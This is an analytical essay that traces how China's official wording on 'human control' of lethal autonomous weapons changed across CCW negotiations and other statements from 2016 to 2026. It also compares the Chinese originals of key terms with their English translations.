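# China's Language on Human Control and Human Responsibility in Autonomous Weapons Talks

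## The Geneva talks and the ideas they turn on

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Most of the governments in those talks accept that people must keep some say over how such weapons are used, but they disagree about what kind, how much and when. Much of the disagreement concerns the phrases "human control", "meaningful human control" and "human judgement". China prefers "human control" and has criticised the other two as vague. Understanding this preference requires some knowledge of the forum, how these weapons operate and the law that governs their use.

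### The treaty and its expert group

The CCW prohibits or restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It is a framework to which states attach separate protocols. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among those the existing protocols cover. The parties hold a Review Conference every five years, with smaller meetings in between.

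The Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS after three years of informal expert meetings, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates to 2014–2016. The name is a little misleading because the group's members are states, and the diplomats, officers and lawyers who attend speak for their governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign organisations attend as observers and have no part in the decision.

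States make that decision by consensus, without a vote, and a text passes if no state formally objects. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes that opposition from any one of the treaty's 128 parties can prevent agreement. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) blamed years of stalemate largely on states that had used the consensus rule to block progress. Switzerland made a similar complaint after the 2021 Review Conference, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. But the power to block agreement is part of what keeps the states whose armies are most able to build these weapons in the talks, and a treaty without those states would restrain little.

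The group's task grew more definite over time. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies*, reproduce the next two mandates: in 2021 the parties told the group to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", and in 2022 they told it to intensify this work. In November 2023 they asked it to formulate by consensus the text of "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could both accept the task. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) repeats the decision and gives the group ten days of meetings a year, with a report due at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 and preferably finished before the end of 2025.

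The group missed the preferred date and used all thirty days. From late 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of comments by the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It adopted the resulting elements text on 4 September 2026. According to United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript and not an official record, the chair described its contents a few days later as a characterisation of LAWS, the application of existing law with related prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability. The text is not a treaty, and the Review Conference that received it gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

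The last week of the talks shows how the need for consensus affects wording. In the machine transcript of the Thursday sitting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explains why he cut an entire paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had, and he could find no alternative. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Wording that survives such negotiations tends to be wording that each government can read in its own way, so a state's assent to the elements text is weak evidence of how that state understands its terms.

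### One drone, from launch to strike

Suppose an army wants to keep armoured vehicles off a stretch of road. An operator takes a small drone with a warhead and loads a map of the area, a forty-minute time limit and a target profile, which describes an armoured vehicle in sensor data (shape, size, heat). He then activates the drone by launching it, and doesn't have to do anything more.

The drone circles while its software compares each object in the camera's view with the profile. When an object matches closely enough, the system identifies it as a possible target. If three vehicles match, the software selects one. The drone then engages the target by diving and exploding. The operator knew what sort of object the drone would attack, but not which vehicle, or exactly when or where. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) mentions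 this lack of knowledge alongside its definition of the weapons. With an ordinary remotely piloted drone, a person watching a screen chooses the vehicle. A weapon can select its own target without artificial intelligence, using only a simple sensor and a fixed profile, though AI can make the system's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

Participants also disagreed about the verbs used to characterise LAWS. The December 2025 *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) described them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by the operator. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had put "identify" back in, and that some participants thought his fix for its side effects inadequate. They worried that the extra verb narrows the class of weapons covered. If a weapon has to perform all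 three functions to count, a drone that selects among vehicles a human analyst has already identified might be excluded.

A United Nations machine transcript preserves in den Bosch's remarks on the final day about how the group understood its characterisation. It depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of the purpose for which engineers designed it. Giving a system a category of targets does not by itself exclude it. In the road example, the category "armoured vehicles in this area" still leaves the choice of vehicle to the drone, so the characterisation covers it. If the operator had instead sent the drone against a particular column that scouts had found that morning, the personnel would have determined the group of targets themselves, and by implication the characterisation would not cover that attack.

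### Where the human stands

An operator can have quite different roles with the same drone, sometimes depending only on a software setting. Military writers describe these roles in relation to a "loop", the cycle of detecting a target, deciding whether to attack it and carrying out the attack.

In one setting, the drone finds a vehicle, sends back a picture and strikes only if the operator approves, which puts him "in the loop".

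In another, the drone reports the vehicle it has selected and attacks fifteen seconds later unless he stops it. This puts him "on the loop". How well he can supervise the drone depends on whether the radio link holds, whether fifteen seconds is long enough to understand the situation, and how many other drones he is watching.

The drone may also have no link, or may carry on when jamming cuts the link. The operator is then "out of the loop", meaning he does not approve the strike and cannot stop it. People still made decisions, but earlier, when they chose the profile, the area and the forty minutes.

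The boundaries between these categories are not firm. A supervised drone that loses its link to the operator becomes unsupervised, unless its designers made it break off the attack. An operator who approves a blurred image in two seconds, for the fiftieth time that day, is formally in the loop but contributes very little to the decision.

### The law the drone has to satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules come up constantly in the Geneva talks.

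- Distinction: parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take every feasible step to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

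An armoured vehicle is about the easiest case for distinction because it is military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a harder one, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone hunting for that bus would identify it correctly but hit it after it had stopped being a military objective. Earlier versions of the rolling text would have limited LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature. By July 2026 the draft no longer contained that restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

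Proportionality is difficult to judge even when the target is a tank. Whether the strike is lawful depends partly on who is near the vehicle when the warhead goes off, and the operator made that estimate up to forty minutes earlier. An operator who approves each strike can check again, and one who supervises the weapon may be able to. If nobody can, the estimate made at launch has to stay accurate for the whole flight. It may well do so on an empty desert road but not on a road through a market town. This is why states that agree on the wording of IHL can still disagree about how much human involvement the law requires.

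### Why the noun and the adjective matter

Delegations have proposed several nouns for the human role, and each would permit different weapons. "Control" suggests power over what the weapon does. A rule requiring it would permit the drone that waits for approval, and the supervised drone while its link works. It would prohibit the drone without a link, unless limits fixed before launch also count as control, as some governments think they do. "Judgement" is a mental act that can be finished before launch. A commander who has thought carefully about the road, the traffic and the hour has exercised it, so a rule built on judgement could permit the drone that nobody can recall. "Involvement" is weaker still, since even pressing the launch button counts. "Responsibility" concerns who answers for the strike. A rule that required only responsibility would permit the drone in any of its settings,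 provided that some officer bore the blame.

The adjective also changes what a rule allows. "Meaningful" sets a standard of quality, which the operator approving blurred images would probably not meet. "Appropriate" lets the standard vary with circumstances. There are good reasons for this, because a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles on the open sea and a drone over a town do not need the same supervision. But it leaves open who decides what is appropriate, and in practice that is likely to be the state using the weapon. "Sufficient" implies a threshold, but it has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what the control must be sufficient for. So although "meaningful control" and "appropriate judgement" sound alike to a casual listener, a rule requiring the first could forbid the drone without a link over a busy road while a rule requiring the second permitted it.

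For much of the negotiation, the rolling text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Acheson, a few participants in January 2026 wanted to add that people must always retain such judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection and engagement of targets. On the last day, by contrast, Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

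Austria and Russia both support human control of autonomous weapons, but what they would do about it has almost nothing in common. At the Preparatory Committee in September 2026, Austria said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons, and it wanted a negotiated protocol. At the same meeting, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but said that states should choose its forms and methods themselves and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Readers likewise can't infer much about China's position from its use of the same words without looking at the meanings and conditions its officials have attached to them.

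### The Chinese documents

The evidence comes from a fairly small set of papers and statements. In its working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, China (2025) lists two earlier position papers as its proposals on military AI. Anand and Puscas include China's 2022 working paper in their comparison of national proposals. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also publishes statements by Chinese delegations, including one from October 2025 that covers LAWS.

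| Date | Document | Type |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Paper for the Fifth Review Conference | Position paper |
| April 2018 | Paper for the expert group | Position paper |
| December 2021 | *Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* | Position paper |
| July 2022 | Paper on LAWS for the expert group | Working paper |
| November 2022 | *Strengthening Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Position paper |
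| October 2025 | Statement on military AI and LAWS | Delegation statement |
| November 2025 | Paper for the CCW's annual meeting | Working paper |
| September 2026 | Statement to the Preparatory Committee | Delegation statement |

None of these binds China in law, and they do not all deserve the same weight.

- A working paper is a written submission to a particular meeting, kept in the UN's records, and is the best evidence of the exact terms China wants in the negotiation.
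- A position paper sets out considered policy, often on a subject much wider than LAWS, so it is strong evidence of the general line and weaker evidence of what China would require of a given weapon.
- A delegation statement is official, but diplomats write it for one day's agenda, and it is most useful for showing a change of emphasis.
- A spokesperson's remark, usually an answer to a reporter, can confirm that a policy still stands and seldom clarifies what a term means.

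The types overlap somewhat because China has also submitted position papers to CCW meetings, where they circulate alongside the working papers. When a spoken remark differs from a written paper, the paper is normally more reliable, especially if China issued it in both Chinese and English, as it did in November 2025.

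## How China's wording on human control changed from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 China criticized the phrases others used for the human role in autonomous weapons but had none of its own. In 2021 it was telling governments that weapons "must be under human control", and its officials have repeated versions of that sentence ever since. They sometimes use "should" instead of "must", and they may refer to control of a weapon, a decision, a war or AI in general. A few of these differences reflect changes in policy, but the rest are probably only differences in wording.

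### A complaint about definitions

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) mentions the human role in the point on definitions, one of four numbered points. China argued that states had to define LAWS before they could usefully discuss anything else about them. It wanted them to concentrate on how to measure autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what people do. It said that the human role needed "a strict definition", and that the terms human judgement and meaningful human control were too vague to replace one.

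China was complaining that two labels were too loose to work as definitions, and it wanted something tighter. Reading the sentence as hostility to human control goes too far. China used the human role to help decide whether a weapon counted as a LAWS, but did not yet present human control as a requirement for every use of a weapon. For the drone that loses its radio link over the road, the human role would help determine whether it belonged to the class of weapons under discussion, not whether the army could launch it.

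The complaint was reasonable, since neither term had an agreed meaning. But China offered no strict definition of its own, and the phrase it later adopted still has no agreed definition. Dropping the word "meaningful" does not seem to make the phrase stricter.

In the same paper, China said it supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, and asked states to be cautious with such weapons in the meantime. An early argument that China's position had shifted rests largely on what happened to this proposal.

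### Control as the thing a LAWS lacks

Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the expert group's week-long session in April 2018 and saw "significant convergence" on the need for new law to keep meaningful human control over weapons. "Convergence" probably overstates the agreement, because she was writing for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted such a law, and several of the largest military powers there had rejected a ban. Still, the phrase "meaningful human control," which China had called vague sixteen months earlier, was evidently going to remain part of the talks.

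China set out its strict definition in a new position paper at that session. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the main passages. China listed five characteristics of LAWS: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. It explained autonomy as the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Evolution meant that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond what people expect.

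China first used the word "control" to describe what these weapons lack. Under its definition, a weapon is a LAWS only if people have no control over it for the whole of its task, so even a little human involvement at any stage seems to exclude it. The drone over the road would probably be excluded too, even with its link gone, because it attacks only objects that match its profile and learns nothing in flight.

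The paper also used "control" in a slightly different sense in a passage on human-machine interaction. China called such interaction "conducive to the prevention of indiscriminate killing and maiming" and traced that harm to "breakaway from human control", meaning a machine that gets away from the people using it. This wording recommended human-machine interaction but did not require it. The fear of a runaway machine appears in almost every later Chinese text that gives a reason for human control.

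On 13 April, the last day of the session, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners in the room noted that the delegation stressed the word "use". Such a ban would leave states free to develop and build these weapons. The announcement still set China apart from the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom, which Kania notes had all explicitly rejected proposals for a ban.

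In 2018 China spoke often at the talks but submitted little in writing. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a disarmament organisation's list of speakers, lists China as speaking on the human element on 11 April and 28 August. China also spoke twelve times on the wording of the group's report in the last two days of August. Britain, France and the United States each submitted a paper on human-machine interaction or human control for the August session. The only Chinese paper in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) is the one from April.

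The pattern was much the same three years later. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists China under the human element on 4 August, then in the September and December sessions. These listings show that China attended, but not what it said. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from March 2026, reports that Chinese statements in the group repeatedly mention the need for systems to stay "always under human control". This is evidence that China used the phrase in spoken statements as well as in its papers, though it doesn't show when China first used it.

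### Control as a requirement

On 13 December 2021, Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented another position paper to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. The South China Morning Post reported that he called for compliance with humanitarian law and more oversight of the spread of military AI. In the paper's paragraph on technological security, China (2021) wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", and that countries must try to make sure people can suspend them at any time. Officials have repeated this sentence since.

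In 2018 China had used the absence of human control to help identify a LAWS, but in 2021 it demanded that weapons be under human control. The word "must" is strong for the 2021 paper, which mostly says what countries "need to" or "should" do. It appears in only one paragraph, where it applies to human control, efforts at suspension and the security of AI data. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same English sentence itself, so the word can't be attributed to an outside translator. The sentence requires weapons to be under human control, but it requires only efforts to ensure that they can be suspended.

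The range of weapons covered also grew, which is the largest change in ten years of Chinese texts on the subject. China's 2016 and 2018 papers were about LAWS, and by 2018 it had defined these so narrowly that few weapons, perhaps none in service, would qualify. The 2021 paper was about military AI as a whole, so "relevant weapon systems" presumably includes many weapons that China would never call LAWS. The drone over the road, which the 2018 list probably left out, now needs human control, though it is unclear what that control would involve.

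China also strengthened its wording on human-machine interaction, which in 2018 it had only called helpful. The later paper says countries need to "implement necessary human-machine interaction" over a weapon's whole life, taking account of the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. The word "necessary" leaves states a lot of discretion, because the paper names no one else to decide how much interaction a given battlefield requires.

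China no longer complained about vague terms or mentioned a binding protocol, as it had in 2016. Its earlier complaint might also have applied to the term it had just adopted. Instead of a protocol, it now asked for "a universal international regime" and norms based on broad consensus.

Seven months later, China (2022) combined control clauses with the five characteristics in a working paper submitted to the expert group. The paper described unacceptable weapons as lacking human control and required acceptable weapons to have it.

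### Some texts use the phrase and some don't

In 2023 China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles on AI in general. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, attributes to the initiative and the 2021 position paper the proposal that all countries, especially major ones, be "prudent and responsible" about military AI. This is advice about governments' general conduct. As the office summarizes it, the initiative adds nothing to the rule about weapons.

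The rule reappeared in October 2024 at the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) says that "relevant weapon systems should remain under human control". The rule covers the same systems as in 2021, but "must" has become "should". "Remain" is also new, and suggests that human control already exists and that countries ought to preserve it. The delegation also called for a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". It did not specify those conditions, but it hoped for early agreement on definition, characterisation and scope.

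A year later, the phrase "human control" was missing. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the delegation asked countries to show restraint in developing AI weapon systems and to ensure that the use of AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". The Chinese original, *中国代表团在第 80 届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, doesn't mention "human control" in its passage on military AI either, so translation didn't cause the omission.

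"Controllable" is a weaker idea because it describes a property of the technology, and a system can be controllable without a person controlling it. The October 2025 speech is not the latest text available, so it isn't enough to conclude that China was backing away from human control.

The absence of the phrase "human control" from a Chinese document is, on its own, very little evidence of a change in policy. On 27 November 2025, China issued two documents that touch on military AI, and only one mentions human control. In its white paper on arms control, the State Council office wrote that it is essential to ensure "that all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". China's *Working paper* (2025), addressed to the CCW's annual meeting, does not mention human control. Its closest line encourages countries to improve their "control capacities" in managing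 conventional weapons, which refers to how governments look after their arsenals. The working paper was mostly about landmines, the treaty's membership and cooperation, and China apparently saw no need to restate all its views on AI there.

The white paper also uses the word "controllable", in the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable military applications of AI". Both expressions appear in the same chapter, so the delegation in October probably did not mean to replace one with the other.

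The stated purpose of control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". An action is unauthorised when nobody with the power to order it has done so, so a strike on a crowded market would not be unauthorised if the right officer ordered it. The office uses nearly the same language about nuclear weapons elsewhere in the white paper, where it says that strict management prevents "unauthorized or accidental launch" and describes a highly centralised command. The parallel suggests that control here means, at least in part, that weapons do what the chain of command orders and nothing else. Protecting civilians is a separate concern, which the white paper addresses by requiring military AI to comply with IHL. The office also wrote that "human primacy must be upheld" and that people should be the decisive element in the outcome of a war. These claims are broader, and it is not obvious how anyone would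 apply them to a particular weapon.

### A general and an ambassador in 2026

Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, repeated the rule with "must" in March. Meng Xiangqing gave the fullest spoken version of it on 30 May, at a parallel session of the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence forum in Singapore where he led China's delegation. According to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, he made several claims about control.

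He said that final decision-making authority over weapon systems must stay in human hands, and that people must at all times keep control of "war and relevant weapon systems". He also said that China opposes the development and use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. As his reason, he gave the familiar warning that letting algorithms control matters of life and death could lead to a technological loss of control, and he mentioned *The Terminator*.

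He added decisions and wars to the usual list. He had just been talking about large AI models that support decisions in recent conflicts. Such a model may not be connected to any weapon, so a rule about weapon systems alone would not cover it. "Final decision-making authority" may also require less than it seems to. On a loose reading, an operator who launches a drone and then loses contact has kept final authority, because he made the last human decision about it. On a stricter reading, a person must approve the strike itself. The newspaper's account is consistent with both readings.

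Meng's opposition to *development* would go further than the delegation's statement of April 2018, when China wanted to ban only use. The same words in a Chinese working paper would be a major change, but these come from a newspaper's paraphrase of an answer at a conference. One verb in such a paraphrase is weak evidence of a new policy on what China's own arms industry may build.

Two weeks later, on 15 June, the disarmament ambassador Shen Jian spoke at UN informal exchanges on military AI. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarises his position as being that all relevant weapon systems "should remain under human control at all times", which is very close to the 2024 wording. Unlike Meng, he did not extend human control beyond weapons to decisions and wars.

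| Date | Speaker or document | Setting | What people are to control | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Position paper | CCW Review Conference | Nothing specified; the human role needs defining | None |
| April 2018 | Position paper | Expert group | Nothing required; lack of control marks a LAWS | None |
| December 2021 | Position paper, presented by Li Song | CCW Review Conference | Relevant weapon systems | Must |
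| October 2024 | Chinese delegation | UN First Committee | Relevant weapon systems | Should |
| October 2025 | Chinese delegation | UN First Committee | Use of AI, to be "controllable" | Should |
| November 2025 | White paper | Published by the State Council office | All relevant weapons systems | "Essential to ensure" |
| March 2026 | Jiang Bin | Reply to a media question | All relevant weapon systems | Must |
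| May 2026 | Meng Xiangqing | Shangri-La Dialogue | Decisions, war, relevant weapon systems | Must |
| June 2026 | Shen Jian | UN informal exchanges | All relevant weapon systems | Should |

The choice between "must" and "should" in the last column varies more with the speaker and the occasion than with the year, so it is not good evidence that China's resolve weakened in 2024 and recovered in 2026. The two men who spoke for the defence side in 2026 used "must", while the diplomats at UN meetings in New York and elsewhere used "should". The 2021 paper doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because a diplomat presented it and it uses "must", but it was a considered policy document and the others were speeches. Shen's wording comes from a summary, so the verb may be the summary writer's own.

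The white paper added the word "all", which probably doesn't broaden the scope of the wording. "All relevant weapon systems" covers the same weapons as "relevant weapon systems" until someone specifies which systems are relevant, and none of these texts does so.

The phrase "at all times" is harder to dismiss. The 2021 sentence required suspension to be possible "at any time" but set no time requirement for control. If Shen's words mean what they appear to, a drone that keeps flying after its link fails breaks the rule from that moment. But according to the Lieber Institute's account, Chinese delegates in the expert group habitually say "always", so Shen may not have introduced anything new.

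### Kania's reading and the later record

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, published a comparison of the two position papers then available four days after the delegation's statement of April 2018. She found "an interesting evolution". China had supported a binding protocol in 2016, but in its April 2018 paper it mentioned only "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". She argued that the same paper defined LAWS so narrowly that a ban on them could be symbolic and tacitly legitimise all other autonomous weapons. A highly autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it could tell soldiers from civilians, or if it had a failsafe for shutting it down.

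She also noted that the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day the delegation proposed its ban, and that a 2011 Chinese military dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. That definition is far broader than the diplomats' list. She concluded that China was keeping its options open through "strategic ambiguity", possibly to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about such weapons.

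Her claim about the binding protocol has held up only partly, because China did not drop the idea in 2018. She based the claim on an omission in one document, and the two papers of November 2025 show how unreliable such omissions are as evidence. China's delegation proposed a protocol within days of that document. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, describe China as "repeatedly supporting a legal ban on LAWS" while promoting a narrow understanding of them.

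But China's support did weaken after Kania wrote. In 2016 China backed a protocol without conditions. By October 2024 it wanted one "when conditions are ripe", and both the delegation in 2025 and Meng in 2026 attached much the same condition. The 2025 delegation said there first had to be consensus on working characterisations and on the scope of regulation. The consensus rule gives China a say over whether that condition is ever met. In the white paper's chapters on outer space and biological weapons, the State Council office explicitly calls for legally binding agreements. In the section on military AI, it asks for a "governance framework based on broad consensus" and mentions no binding instrument. That omission is weak evidence, for the reason already given, but the contrast within a single document may reflect weaker support for binding rules on military AI.

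Kania's criticism of the narrow definition was stronger. China kept the five characteristics and put them into its 2022 working paper. Chinese delegates dispute the word "narrow". The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who interviewed some of them and found that they thought rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. That is a serious answer to the criticism that the definition describes unrealistic weapons, but not to the criticism that weapons just short of the definition escape the ban. The 2021 sentence partly addresses the second criticism, because China now says that weapons outside the five characteristics must be under human control. Much of the gap that Kania identified therefore now depends on the meaning of "human control" rather than the definition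 of LAWS.

Her least noticed prediction, and perhaps her best, was that the Chinese military was unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons onto a battlefield, because its command culture prizes centralised control and places little trust even in its own officers. She expected it to accept people supervising weapons rather than operating them, as long as it was sure of keeping control. China's later phrases about unauthorised actions and technological runaway fit that expectation fairly well.

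The texts reveal little about China's motive. Its wording could reflect a wish to keep its freedom of action, or a failure of its foreign ministry and military to agree on the details. China's conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits either explanation. In September it let the expert group adopt its report by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the Preparatory Committee, although the elements text in that report requires human judgement, a term China had rejected as vague ten years earlier. In October the General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China abstained. It may have objected to the forum, since it holds that these talks belong in the CCW, or it may have thought that conditions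 were still not ripe. In the same article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, describes China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity", almost exactly as Kania had described it in 2018.

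## The Chinese terms and how they are translated

Some of the ambiguity in China's position comes from translation. Delegates who don't read Chinese depend on English versions, which sometimes set stricter requirements for weapons than the Chinese and sometimes looser ones. The most striking case is a spokesman's answer from March 2026, whose English version includes a clause about keeping weapons under human control that the Chinese version lacks. Comparing the two versions of a document will reveal such differences but seldom the reasons for them.

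### Which version counts

China's working paper on LAWS from July 2022 matters most because it has the fullest official account of which autonomous weapons China would accept. The English file on the UN's website, China (2022), is headed "Unofficial Translation". In August the UN reissued the text without that heading as a numbered document, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), labelled "English only".

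These labels are compatible. "English only" indicates which language the UN circulated and doesn't make the English authoritative. Nobody seems to have revised the translation between the two versions, since both contain the misprint "Parities" for "Parties". Other governments will cite the numbered English text, but where it differs from the Chinese, the Chinese is probably the better guide to what officials in Beijing approved.

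The paper's key passages appear in Chinese in *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The glossary cites China's own Chinese-language file, and its English edition is *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The glossary's working group included professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Its members know the field well, but their definitions are the work of scholars and don't bind the government.

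Five later texts exist in both languages.

- November 2023: *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), a spokesman's answer from China's Ministry of National Defense.
- April 2025: a submission to the UN on military AI, in Chinese *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件* and in English *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.
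- October 2025: the statement to the UN's First Committee, for which China put both versions in one file.
- November 2025: the working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, in Chinese *工作文件* (2025), which the UN issued with the label "English and Chinese only".
- March 2026: *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, another answer from the defence ministry.

None of these texts has a clause about which language prevails.

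| Chinese | Pinyin | Literal sense | English in the documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 人类控制 | rénlèi kòngzhì | Control by humans | "Human control"; once "absolute human control" | "Absolute" stands where the Chinese has "always" |
| 有意义的人类控制 | yǒu yìyì de rénlèi kòngzhì | Human control that has meaning | "Meaningful human control" | CISS uses a Chinese phrase closer to "purposeful human control" |
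| 人类判断 | rénlèi pànduàn | Human judgement | "Human judgement" | 判断 alone also becomes "orientation" |
| 人机交互 | rénjī jiāohù | Exchange between person and machine | "Human-machine interaction" | In computing the Chinese term concerns interfaces |
| 介入 | jièrù | To step in | "Intervention" | Can also mean involvement |
| 干预 | gānyù | To intervene | "Intervention" | Same English as 介入 |
| 参与 | cānyù | To take part | "Intervention" (CISS) | "Involvement" would be closer |
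| 可控 | kěkòng | Able to be controlled | "Manageable"; "controllable" | One Chinese word, two English ones |
| 管控 | guǎnkòng | To manage and control | "Manage and control"; "control" | Concerns oversight more than operation |
| 中止 | zhōngzhǐ | To break off partway | "Suspend"; "intervention" (CISS) | Sounds identical to 终止 |
| 终止 | zhōngzhǐ | To bring to an end | "Terminate" | Sounds identical to 中止 |
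| 责任 | zérèn | Responsibility, duty or liability | "Responsibility"; once "accountability" | Wider than either English word |
| 问责 | wènzé | To call to account | "Accountability" | Names a procedure |
| 以人为本 | yǐ rén wéi běn | To take people as the root | "People-centered"; "human-oriented" | A general principle that gives the operator no particular task |

### "Always", "absolute" and "must"

The core phrase, 处于人类控制之下 (chǔyú rénlèi kòngzhì zhī xià), translates almost word for word as "under human control", but the words around it are harder to translate.

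In 2023 the defence ministry's spokesman wanted weapon systems to be 永远 (yǒngyuǎn), "always", under human control. The ministry translated this as "absolute human control over these weapon systems", which replaces a word about time with one about degree. The supervised drone over the road is arguably always under human control, but hardly under absolute human control. An English reader could conclude that the ministry had ruled out autonomous targeting altogether, which the Chinese doesn't support.

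The 2022 paper uses a different adverb, 始终 (shǐzhōng), which is also translated as "always". It combines the characters for "beginning" and "end", so it fits a single operation from launch to strike. 永远 is closer to "forever" and would suit a concern about machines someday escaping human control. Translating both as "always" removes this difference, though it is slight and Chinese officials may not intend it.

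In the April 2025 submission, China wrote 确保由人控制相关武器系统, or "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". The character 由 (yóu) marks who performs the action, here people. The foreign ministry's English version reads that the systems "must be under human control", which describes the weapon's condition instead. The word "must" has no counterpart in the Chinese.

The same thing happened in March 2026, on a larger scale. Jiang Bin said in Chinese that military uses of AI 应坚持由人主导, roughly "should keep to being led by people". The ministry's English version translates this principle as "human primacy must be upheld", then adds a rule missing from the Chinese text, that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". Jiang may have said the extra clause and the ministry's editors may have cut it from the Chinese, or the translator may have added a familiar line from earlier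 papers.

The "must" in English reports of Jiang's answer is weak evidence of a firm demand, because his word was 应 (yīng), which usually means "should". The CISS translators, however, rendered the same character as "shall" in their entry on controllability, so 应 can mean either "should" or "shall", the two verbs that divided delegations in Geneva.

### Controllable, manageable and controlled

可控 (kěkòng) combines the characters for "can" and "control". Like the English "controllable", it describes the machine rather than what people are doing with it. A drone is controllable if its link works and it obeys an order to break off, even if the operator is asleep. Engineers could therefore satisfy a rule about controllability before the drone left the factory, whereas a rule about human control would require the army to comply on every flight.

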